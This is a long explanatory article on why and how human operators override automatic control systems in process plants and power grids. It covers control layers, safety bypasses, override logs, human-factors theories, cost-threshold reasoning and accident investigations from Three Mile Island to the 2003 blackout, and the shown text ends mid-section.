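# Operator overrides of automated control in power grids and process plants

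## Automatic control in grids and plants, and what counts as an override

Power grids and process plants run under automatic control. A process plant is an installation, such as an oil refinery, a chemical works or an offshore platform, where material flows more or less continuously through vessels and pipes while computers adjust the valves and pumps. On a grid, computers match the output of power stations and batteries to customers' consumption. Control room operators monitor both and can nearly always intervene. An override is any operator action that replaces, changes or blocks what an automatic system would otherwise do. The term is neutral, since an override can correct a fault in the automation or cause an accident, and sometimes the operator is only acting on information the software lacks.

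Plants and grids both use several layers of automatic control, and the effect of an override depends heavily on which layer it acts on.

### The layers of a process plant

The bottom layer consists of control loops. A control loop is a sensor, a controller and an actuator that together hold one quantity at its target, which engineers call the setpoint. Take a tank that fills through one pipe and drains through another. A gauge measures the level, the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, and the difference, the error *e*, determines how far the outlet valve opens. The usual rule adds three terms:

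output = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The valve therefore responds to the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. The direction of the response must suit the valve. A controller that acts in the wrong direction usually becomes unstable within minutes, according to a troubleshooting guide by the engineer Brian Sullivan, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020).

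A tank level needs a control loop because, unlike many processes, it does not settle at a new steady value after a disturbance. If the feed increases and the outflow stays the same, the level rises until the tank overflows. If the loop is out of service, the inflow exceeds the outflow by two cubic metres an hour, and the tank has ten cubic metres of free space, somebody has five hours to notice before it overflows.

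Loops in the same unit disturb one another. In a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, more heat at the bottom also changes the temperature at the top. Model predictive control (MPC) sits above the loops to deal with this. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) describes MPC as using a dynamic model of the process to adjust all the inputs together while accounting for their interactions. Engineers set a low and a high limit for each input, as well as limits on results such as product quality, pressure and valve position. Within these limits, the controller computes the most profitable operating point and sends new targets to the loops, typically every minute. If the limits conflict, weights that the engineers chose beforehand determine which one is relaxed.

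The profit comes from running close to a limit without crossing it. Boder, in *Switching off*, compares this with cruise control set to 69 miles an hour on a 70-mile-an-hour motorway, a margin that few human drivers could hold for long. Running this close to the limit depends on the controller's model of the process. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) describes model predictive control (MPC) as the state of the art in process control, but adds that even a well-designed controller may perform worse when the process changes in unexpected ways.

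The safety system is separate from both layers, with its own sensors, logic and final element, often a valve. It stops all or part of the plant when a dangerous condition arises. Engineers call this kind of automatic logic an interlock or a trip. In its inspection guide for offshore oil and gas, HSE, Britain's health and safety regulator, treats it as good practice for such a system to work without any operator response. Alarms, which are usually part of the ordinary control system, sound earlier and give operators a chance to correct a deviation before it reaches the trip point. In the tank, the loop might hold the level at 50 per cent, an alarm might sound at 80, and an independent switch might close the inlet at 90.

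The independence matters because a faulty level gauge may cause the tank to overfill, and protection that relied on the same gauge would fail too. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, reflects this. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that a company may credit its ordinary control system with cutting a risk by a factor of ten at most, unless it builds that system to the safety standard.

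### The layers of a power grid

Grid control centers on the frequency of the alternating current, which holds steady when supply and demand match, at 60 hertz in North America. When a large generator fails, frequency drops across the connected system. NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, describes the response in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) as a sequence of overlapping controls. The spinning mass of the remaining generators immediately gives up some of its energy. Within seconds, governors, which are speed controllers on the individual machines, raise output enough to stop the fall but not to bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

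Automatic generation control (AGC) does that over the following minutes. It collects measurements every two to six seconds and computes how far each control area is out of balance, a figure called the area control error (ACE). Leaving aside small corrections for meters and clocks,

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number, is the area's agreed share in supporting frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. NERC works through an area that is buying 300 megawatts and receiving 310, with B at −50 and frequency at 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10 and the second term adds back 5, so the error is −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts more even though frequency is slightly high, because it is drawing more from its neighbours than its duty to pull frequency down would justify.

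Dispatch, the instructions that tell power stations and batteries how much to produce or absorb, is slower and concerns cost. ERCOT's *Real Time 101* (2026) describes how software for the Texas grid matches generation with demand at the least cost every five minutes while keeping power lines within their limits. An earlier ERCOT training course (2024) lists the software's inputs, which include generators' price offers, each unit's limits and the network's constraints. For example, a town might need 150 megawatts when a distant station offers power at $20 a megawatt-hour, a local one offers it at $50, and the line from the distant station can carry only 100 megawatts. The cheapest feasible dispatch is then 100 megawatts from the distant station and 50 from the local one. Like MPC, dispatch software finds the best operating point within limits and passes the result to a faster control system.

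Protective relays are the grid's counterpart to interlocks. A relay opens a circuit when a measurement crosses a threshold. Under-frequency relays, for example, disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second after frequency falls to a preset value. This keeps the rest of the system from collapsing, which no operator could act fast enough to prevent.

### The forms an override takes

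The simplest override is manual mode, in which the operator rather than the algorithm sets the valve or other output. AIChE reports that operators of ethylene plants commonly put control loops into manual while they swap one cracking heater for another, because the swap causes a larger disturbance than the controller handles well.

When an operator changes a setpoint, the control algorithm keeps running but works toward the new target. Operators sometimes do this after a disturbance to make the controller respond faster. Not every setpoint change is an override. A simple loop doesn't compute its own target, so entering one for a new product grade is part of the operator's ordinary job. Where MPC computes the target, replacing it is an override. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017), which treats operator handover as mandatory in industrial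 control, adds such an override to the optimisation as a constraint. The controller minimises the cost J(r) over all targets r, subject to r_j = the operator's value, and so finds the best values for the other targets.

Operators can also leave MPC switched on and narrow its limits until it can barely act. Boder describes a refinery where the optimiser on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, had been off for a long time. Over months or years, the operators had tightened most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had no freedom to optimise. Boder, a consultant who sells advanced control, calls this the most common problem he has met with such controllers, though he is drawing on his own experience and not a count. This complicates the study of overrides, because a controller can show as "on" while operators are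 in effect fixing every target themselves.

Grid operators often bias an input to the software that schedules generation. In the United States, independent system operators (ISOs) run regional grids and their power markets, and all of them let their operators adjust the market software's inputs and outputs, according to California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). California's operators, for example, add megawatts to the demand forecast before the evening peak. The software then schedules more generation than the original forecast would require, still at the lowest cost for the demand level the operators chose.

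Some software only recommends actions, which take effect only if a person accepts them, so rejecting a recommendation counts as an override. When a control engineer in Britain rejects a cheaper available unit that the software proposes and chooses a more expensive one, the decision counts as a skip. Overrides are harder to define with newer tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a grid control room system that presents evidence for and against a range of options instead of proposing one. An operator who picks the third option on the list has not overridden the tool, because it had no default.

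Operators can block instructions that would otherwise go out automatically. If a faulty measurement leads California ISO's software to order a power station to shut down, the operator can stop that order before it reaches the station or block the whole five-minute solution. The software also blocks its own solutions when a result passes a threshold, for example when demand appears to halve from one interval to the next. This is not an override, because no operator acts. Operators can also issue instructions that the software did not produce. California ISO calls this an exceptional dispatch, and a typical example is an order to start a generator to support local voltage.

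A bypass is an override that disables a protective function, such as an interlock or relay. A technician testing a pressure sensor may bypass its signal so that the test does not shut down the plant. HSE distinguishes input bypasses, which block one sensor's signal, from output bypasses, which disable the shutdown logic or the final valve. Output bypasses call for more care because the same valve may protect against several hazards.

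### Overriding an optimiser and bypassing protection

Overriding an optimiser usually costs money. California ISO's market monitors put the excess cost of exceptional dispatches at about $8.4 million for 2025, and a plant with clamped limits runs further from its most profitable point. The interlocks and relays remain in service whatever the operator's reason for the override.

A bypass tends to look free, or even profitable, because production continues where it would otherwise have stopped. Its price is a higher chance of harm on the day when the protection has to work. Take a protective function that fails on one demand in a hundred, and suppose that operators bypass it for 1 per cent of the year, which is less than four days. If a dangerous condition is equally likely at any time and nothing else stands in for the missing protection, the chance that the function fails when the plant needs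 it is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02

Four days of bypass have doubled it.

The rules for bypasses follow from this arithmetic. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Operators Hymn sheet* (2023), a plain-language guide for plant staff, says they cannot run the process with any part of a safety loop bypassed unless the company has specified other measures and applies them. The second edition of IEC 61511, as Derbyshire reports, requires companies to define the longest time a safety system may stay in bypass and to provide compensating measures meanwhile. In Norway, Havtil's *§ 26 Safety systems*, a regulation for the petroleum industry, requires companies to decide on such measures in advance. HSE's inspectors treat a bypass of an emergency shutdown function as a concern if it lasts longer than one shift. Far fewer such rules apply to optimisers. On most sites, Boder writes, operators make the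 final decision and can switch advanced control off.

The line between the two is less clear in practice than in the definitions, because some protection is built into the ordinary control system. For example, an "override controller" is an automatic device that takes over a valve when, say, the level in a vessel gets too high. The name does not refer to an operator's override. AIChE describes how operators put a badly configured override controller into manual and fix its output at an extreme so that it stops interfering with the main loop. On a control-room screen this looks like any other loop in manual mode, but it has the effect of a bypass. On grids, by contrast, operators often override the dispatch software to keep the system secure, and leaving the software alone may be cheaper but riskier.

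### What an override is not

Two other situations are easily mistaken for overrides. In one, the operator does a task that nobody has automated. Grid engineers still work out many remedies for overloaded lines by hand, using simulations and experience, because they have few automated tools for the job, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note. If they switch a line out of service on that basis, they are not overriding an automatic decision. In the other, the operator takes over from automation that has broken down. An older North American rule, WECC's *Standard BAL-005-0b*, requires grid operators to run AGC continuously unless this harms reliability, and to adjust generation by hand if AGC has stopped working. Only an operator who switches AGC off because it is making matters worse is overriding it.

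Overrides are harder to define when market software schedules the generators. *Operator-Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets*, a paper from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, discusses how difficult it is to build every physical and operational constraint into the software. Starting a generator to satisfy a constraint that the software lacks still counts as an override, because it changes the schedule the software produced.

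In the other situation, the operator fails to step in. Someone who sees the tank's high-level alarm and does nothing does not stop any automatic system from working as designed. The human part of the protection fails, and companies do rely on that part. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* recognises alarms for which the operator's response is itself the safety function, with a credited risk reduction factor of up to ten in the lower class and more than ten in the higher. The industry guidance that HSE's inspectors use advises against claiming a failure rate better than one in a hundred demands for any function that needs a person to act. Shelving such an alarm, which means silencing it temporarily, is a bypass, however, because it removes the signal that should prompt the response.

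### Override logs

Ideally, an override log records the time and size of each override, the operator's reason for it and the outcome, but few logs include all four.

The company that runs a plant keeps the bypass log itself. According to the trade site Instrumentation Tools, IEC 61511 requires the company to log the status of every bypass, with authorisation for each and an indication that it is active. HSE inspectors read these logs alongside the risk assessments and work permits, check that the outgoing shift tells the incoming one about active bypasses, and expect regular audits. On older plants with key switches, staff have to account for each key in a bypass panel as they would for an electronic entry.

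For ordinary controllers, the plant's data system can store the mode of each loop minute by minute. AIChE's guide uses these records to calculate a service factor, which is the average of scores given to each minute, 1 if the loop is in use and 0 if it is not. A service factor above 90 per cent is good and one below 50 per cent is poor. The analyst has to check the controller's status as well as its mode, because an upper controller can read "automatic" while the loop beneath it is not using its output. The service factor shows the amount of manual operation but not the reason for it.

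US grid operators publish records of some of their overrides. FERC (2018) requires each regional operator to report every operator-initiated commitment (in essence, a generator that an operator orders to run), with its size, transmission zone, reason and start time. The operator must post the report on a public website within 30 days of the end of the month. The report doesn't have to include the outcome or the schedule that the software would have produced on its own. The rule also doesn't cover biased forecasts or blocked instructions, which California ISO's market monitors include in their annual report.

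Not every row in the report is an override either. PJM (2018), which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, told its members that the report covers commitments made after the day-ahead market for reasons other than minimising cost, "whether manual or automated". It allows three reason codes for why a commitment was made: system-wide capacity, constraint management and voltage support. All three describe what the grid needed. An operator who starts an extra generator because the demand forecast looks wrong would presumably enter "system-wide capacity", and the log would not record the doubt about the forecast.

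## Explanations of why operators override

Psychologists and engineers have proposed several explanations for overrides, and these lead to different predictions about when operators will intervene and how well.

### Lost practice and the hardest cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation may increase the problems with human operators that designers hope it will remove. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to handle the rest, which typically arise in abnormal conditions. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with hardly any practice, because the automation handles the ordinary ones.

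An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, but control skills fade without use. After years of watching a screen, the same operator may overshoot, correct and overshoot again. These corrections add to the workload when something is already wrong with the plant. They also make the fault harder to diagnose, because an odd reading might come from the plant or from the operator's last move.

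Operators' knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge notes that when operators ran plants by hand, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from the automation during an upset has to act without that preparation. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, attributes loss of skill among turbine operators at Swedish nuclear plants to too little practice in training and in live operation.

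Even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so operators have to rely on alarms to detect trouble. A working controller can also hide a developing fault. If a tank leaks, the level loop closes the outlet valve a little to compensate. The level stays at its setpoint, and only the valve position looks unusual. The level begins to fall only once the valve is fully closed, and by then the leak may be large.

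Bainbridge argued that operators can't verify a computer's decisions one by one, because companies install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Operators who rarely intervene will therefore tend to do so late and clumsily, and better automation may make this worse by giving them even less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions, erodes the skills that oversight requires.

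Bainbridge's account also suggests that operators override automation that works well in order to keep up their skills. She knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She wrote that skill matters to operators partly because it assures them that they can take over and partly because their status depends on it. One of her remedies was to let them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The night-shift story is a single anecdote, but it is a reason to interpret override counts with caution, since an override that the plant did not need may give operators practice that helps them in a later one.

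*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises treating variation in how people work as a liability, and argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work if people could not adapt. If so, two shifts that override the same controller differently may both be responding sensibly to conditions. But variation can also do harm. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003), which draws on visits to more than five American refineries, describes operators who are supposed to close a valve in small steps over half an hour but find this tedious and close it in two large steps. The resulting upset can last for hours, and the operator may never connect it with the valve.

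### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Most later work uses the vocabulary that psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Honeywell engineer Victor Riley set out in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance.

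Misuse often consists of an operator failing to override the automation when they should have, so an override log doesn't record it directly. Disuse leaves entries in the log, but the entries alone don't show whether the operator was wrong to intervene.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Take an alarm that detects 99 per cent of dangerous conditions and sounds in only 1 per cent of the checks when nothing is wrong. If one check in a thousand coincides with real danger, the share of alarms that are genuine is

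(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

About ten alarms in eleven are false, even though the alarm is accurate by any ordinary standard. An operator who expects the next alarm to be false has learned correctly from experience, but whether it is sensible to ignore or disable the alarm depends on the losses at stake.

The concept of abuse attributes overrides partly to the people who designed the job, rather than to the operator alone. It also covers cases in which managers prevent an override. In a standard example, a policy of refusing train operators manual control in bad weather contributed to the fatal collision described in the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

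Parasuraman and Riley were cautious about predicting whether people will use automation, because trust, workload and risk all influence the decision but interact, and individuals differ widely. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that training alone does not prevent the bias.

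### Trust and reliability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, so an operator may trust a controller and still run the plant by hand because switching the controller on takes too long.

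The central idea is calibration, the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse of the automation, and too little leads to disuse. Trust also needs to be specific to each function and operating condition. An operator may have reason to trust a level loop but not the optimiser above it, or to trust the optimiser in steady running but not during a change of feed. An operator with the same level of trust in the whole control system will override too much in some conditions and too little in others.

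Operators base their trust in automation on how it has performed, whether they understand its method, and what they believe its designers intended. Their feelings also affect that trust. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerisation took him away from those signs.

Trust in a controller and reliance on it reinforce each other. An operator who distrusts a controller switches it off and then can't see how it would have performed, so the distrust persists. This is especially true of automation that acts directly on the plant, such as a pump controller, which gives the operator nothing to observe while it is off. If the operator trusts the controller and keeps it on, they see it work and may check it less often, so trust can grow despite occasional faults. A small difference in initial trust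 could therefore lead one operator to run equipment in automatic and another to run the same equipment in manual.

Operators may continue to override a controller long after engineers have repaired it. According to Lee and See, operators also tend to favour manual control when they are more confident in themselves than in the automation, a claim that researchers have tested in laboratory experiments. If so, operators who know their skills have faded will intervene less. By Bainbridge's argument, they will also intervene less effectively.

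### Six causes

Together, these theories and observations from plants suggest six causes of overrides, which can overlap.

- **The controller is faulty.** Its model or tuning may have been wrong from the start, or the process may have changed since. Boder gives the example of a unit that runs at a different feed rate and no longer responds as the model predicts. The override may limit the damage, but the lasting remedy is to repair the controller.
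- **The controller lacks a fact the operator has.** In a catalytic cracker that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, one loop responded to a falling temperature by adding hot catalyst, which works if the air supply is constant. When a blower failure cut the air by half, the temperature fell for a different reason, and more catalyst would have lowered it further. The plant's official procedure told operators to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add catalyst. The loop was working as designed, but it had no measurement of the air.
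- **The controller's objective differs from the operator's.** An optimiser may push the plant towards the wrong limits because engineers set up its objective badly. It may also do exactly what they intended and run close to a limit where the operator would like more room. Krebsbach and Musliner warn that a plant in such a corner can deteriorate quickly once one of the optimiser's assumptions fails. Operators who simply prefer to run the unit themselves, whom Boder has also met, belong here too.
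- **Trust is too low or too high.** Low trust produces needless overrides and high trust produces missing ones. Boder thinks it reasonable for operators to switch off a controller that nobody has taught them to use, which can happen to anyone who was on leave during the training.
- **The operator is under pressure from workload, production targets or fear of blame.** Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people overrode a computer much more often when their workload was heavy. Workload also affects the size of an override. Boder reports that operators tend to switch off a whole controller when one part of it causes trouble, because isolating that part takes effort.
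- **The override is planned.** Tests, start-up and maintenance often require manual mode or a bypass, and so would Bainbridge's practice periods. Such overrides are no evidence that the automation performs badly, and an analyst who counts them as complaints will overstate its faults.

A single log entry can have several explanations. An operator might choose a low temperature setpoint to compensate for a missing air measurement or a faulty model, or because they prefer a wider margin. Telling these apart requires knowing the state of the plant at the time, and preferably having the operator's own account.

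### When an override pays

An operator may have a good reason to doubt the automation and still do better to leave it alone. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, analyse such choices in terms of the utilities of the automatic and manual options. A simple version needs four quantities:

- p, the operator's probability that the automation is wrong
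- C_a, the loss from leaving wrong automation alone
- C_o, the loss from overriding correct automation
- k, the effort of overriding, expressed as a cost

Assume that an override prevents the whole of C_a when the automation is wrong. Leaving the automation alone then has an expected loss of p · C_a. Overriding has an expected loss of (1 − p) · C_o + k. Overriding pays when

p · C_a > (1 − p) · C_o + k

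which rearranges to

p > (C_o + k) / (C_a + C_o)

Suppose that a plant loses $1,000,000 in damaged equipment and spoiled product if its optimiser is wrong and the operator does nothing, and gives up $20,000 of profit if the optimiser is right and the operator switches to manual. With k set to zero, the operator should override when the probability that the optimiser is wrong exceeds 20,000 / 1,020,000, or about 2 per cent. An operator who is 95 per cent sure that the optimiser is right should therefore still override it. Over a hundred such decisions, on average, 95 overrides would be needless and cost $1.9 million in total, while the other five would save $5 million. Most of an operator's overrides can therefore be unnecessary even when the operator's judgement is good.

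The costs are reversed for a protective trip. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $200,000, while bypassing the trip in real danger leads to a $10,000,000 accident. Operators should then bypass the trip only if they are more than about 98 per cent sure that it is false (10,000,000 / 10,200,000). An operator who is 95 per cent sure should let it act. A hundred bypasses at that confidence would save $19 million in lost production and cause $50 million in accidents. Since 95 of them would end well, operators could easily conclude that bypassing is safe. If the alarm in the earlier example triggered this trip, the trip would be false about 91 per cent of the time, still too low to justify a bypass.

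The figures are invented, and the calculation does not justify bypassing a trip at 99 per cent. It puts a monetary value on injuries and leaves out the permissions and compensating measures that safety rules require.

### When the operator bears different costs

Operators bear only part of the organisation's losses. If they bear the same share of C_a and C_o, say 1 per cent of each, and overriding takes no effort, the threshold for overriding stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The threshold changes if they bear a larger share of one loss than of the other.

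Suppose that an operator feels the whole $200,000 of a needless shutdown, because managers will demand an explanation, but only $500,000 of the accident, because most of that loss would fall on others. The operator's threshold is then 500,000 / 700,000, or about 71 per cent. Between 71 and 98 per cent, a bypass appeals to the operator but is bad for the organisation. Managers could change those incentives by no longer blaming operators for false trips, but not by telling them to be more careful.

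Fear of blame can also discourage operators from acting. Grid operators sometimes have to shed load, meaning they disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system. Doing this by hand isn't always an override, but it involves the same kind of choice. The customers who lose power know whom to blame, while it may be harder to assign responsibility for a wider collapse. After the 2003 blackout, a joint US-Canadian task force recommended shielding operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability or retaliation. The follow-up report on the US Department of Energy's website records that Canadian authorities considered existing law sufficient, and that some US state regulators had informally said the same. Such protection lowers the operator's personal C_o.

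Effort has a similar effect, because the operator bears all of it. Suppose the effort of overriding, k, is equivalent to $2,000 in the optimiser example. The organisation's threshold rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. For an operator who feels 1 per cent of the two losses but all of the effort, the threshold is (200 + 2,000) / (10,000 + 200), or about 22 per cent. An operator who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the optimiser is wrong would therefore leave it on, even without trusting it too much, when overriding would be better for the organisation.

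### What the rule leaves out

An operator's estimate of p may be poor. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people can rely too little on automation because they overrate their own abilities or remember its past errors. Better estimates require feedback, which operators often lack. An override prevents them from seeing what the automation would have done, and colleagues may say nothing about a mistake. A refinery trainer told Krebsbach and Musliner that he had recorded operators' errors but would not discuss them with the operators responsible, for fear of causing offense. Explanations from the software do not reliably improve these estimates either. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, explanations made people accept an AI system's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations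 were correct.

The rule also assumes that overriding works. If the operator's intervention succeeds only with probability q, the condition becomes

p > (C_o + k) / (q · C_a + C_o)

At q = 0.5 and k = 0, the optimiser's threshold rises from 2 to about 4 per cent. The fading of operators' skills that Bainbridge describes therefore affects the calculation. A botched intervention can also add losses. Krebsbach and Musliner describe an operator who types 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening. Even if the operator corrects the error immediately, hundreds of pounds of extra material pass through the valve, and the disruption may cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

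People don't usually decide this way either, so the rule is more useful for judging an override afterwards than for describing how the operator reached it. Lee and See point out that experts seldom make conscious calculations or compare every alternative, and that emotion influences their choices even when they have time to think. They add that operators may knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves, a benefit that a calculation for a single decision leaves out. Beck and colleagues identify two errors that better estimates would not prevent. Operators may fail to notice that they have a choice between automatic and manual control, or they may knowingly take the worse option.

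Sometimes operators have no time to form an estimate. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study suggesting that automation may be better suited to handling failures in time-critical situations, and people in most others. Bainbridge divided responses between operators and automation according to how fast the failure develops. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the process down manually. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have rehearsed on a realistic simulator. A failure that develops within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

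## What accident investigations show

Official accident reports contain the most detailed accounts of individual overrides, because investigators can compare instrument records with what the operators remember. The seven incidents below happened at two nuclear power stations, at two chemical plants and on three power grids.

### Emergency cooling at two nuclear plants

In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid. This water flows through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry and no longer cool the reactor.

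Early on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the coolant system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes.

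About two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumps water into the reactor. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank with a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. The level was rising even though the reactor was losing water, because steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the tank. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, operators were conditioned to hold this level steady and feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. They cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core uncovered for long periods, and the core suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that full injection would have prevented this even with a valve stuck open.

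Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not consider this a fundamental explanation. It also criticised the operators' training, the plant's confusing procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from an earlier event. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer. According to the trade site BTW Media, the water level in the pressuriser rose while pressure fell, and the operators interrupted the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same action could cause a serious accident in other circumstances. When the Three Mile Island accident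 happened thirteen months after the memo, operators had still received no new instructions.

Davis-Besse had another serious event on 9 June 1985. One main feedwater pump failed, and then a false signal closed the main steam valves, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. The automation would have started the auxiliary feedwater pumps once the water in the steam generators fell low enough. An operator tried to start them by hand slightly earlier but pressed the wrong buttons, which signalled low steam pressure in both steam generators. That signal would normally mean broken steam pipes, so the control system isolated both steam generators as designed, which also shut out the auxiliary feedwater. The auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and tripped, and both steam generators went dry.

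The operators soon cancelled the wrong signal, but the isolation valves did not reopen. Staff went out to the equipment, opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps, while a colleague started a separate start-up pump. They restored feedwater within about 15 minutes, before any damage to the core. Meanwhile, the reactor's relief valve opened three times and, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 125*, was slow to close the third time.

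One manual action made the loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant much worse, and several others ended it. NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) attributed the event mainly to poor care of the plant's equipment rather than to the operator's slip. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), an advocacy group, similarly noted that a new pressure instrument had already caused false signals, and argued that the event would not have happened if the company had corrected the problem instead of tolerating it.

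### Bypassed interlocks at two chemical plants

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, in groups of similar reactors. Between batches, operators washed each reactor and drained it through a bottom valve on the floor below. An interlock kept this valve shut whenever the reactor was under pressure. The plant also had emergency air hoses that could open the valve despite the interlock, so that operators could move a batch out of a reactor if its pressure was getting too high.

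On 23 April 2004, an operator who had been washing a reactor went downstairs to drain it but stopped at the wrong one, which was in the middle of a batch and contained vinyl chloride, a flammable gas at ordinary pressure. When the bottom valve did not open, he disconnected its normal air supply, attached the emergency air hose and opened the valve. He most likely believed that he was at the clean reactor and that the valve was faulty. Nothing on the lower floor showed him the reactor's pressure. The vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board's official report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), records five deaths, three injuries and the evacuation of the neighbourhood.

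CSB (2007) stated that the explosion at Formosa's Illiopolis plant occurred when the operator overrode an interlock. It also criticised Formosa and the plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, for not doing enough to prevent operators from opening a running reactor, which both companies knew could have serious consequences. *CSB*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, describes two earlier releases. In 2003 an operator at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant opened the bottom valve of the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. The company made improvements at Baton Rouge but decided that Illiopolis didn't need them because its valve controls were different. In February 2004 an operator at Illiopolis bypassed a bottom-valve interlock and released a significant amount. The company then decided to add controls on the interlock but had not done so when the explosion happened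 two months later.

Operators at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, routinely bypassed interlocks when starting the equipment. The plant made the pesticide methomyl and destroyed leftover methomyl in a vessel called the residue treater. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, so operators were supposed to fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat it and only then feed in the waste gradually. Interlocks blocked the feed until the solvent was hot enough. Simpson's *When Workarounds Backfire* reports that the vessel's heater was too small, so workers overrode the interlocks, let waste in early and used the heat of its decomposition to warm the vessel.

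On 28 August 2008, a Bayer chemical unit was restarting after a long shutdown, with a new control system that the operators had little experience of using. They bypassed the interlocks and fed methomyl into a vessel that they had not first filled with solvent. The methomyl accumulated and began a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and so produces more heat. The vessel burst and flew about 50 feet, killing two workers and injuring eight others, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2011). The board blamed multiple deficiencies in the start-up and later noted in a summary that nobody had reviewed and approved the unit's operating procedures beforehand. It also recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically examine what happens when people intentionally bypass a safeguard (CSB, 2017). Analysts miss this risk if they assume that every interlock will be in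 service.

### Safeguards switched off for repair on two grids

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. One contributing failure involved an override at MISO, the organisation that monitored the grid across much of the Midwest. MISO normally ran a state estimator every five minutes. This program combines thousands of measurements into a consistent picture of the network, which a companion program uses to test whether losing one more line would overload others.

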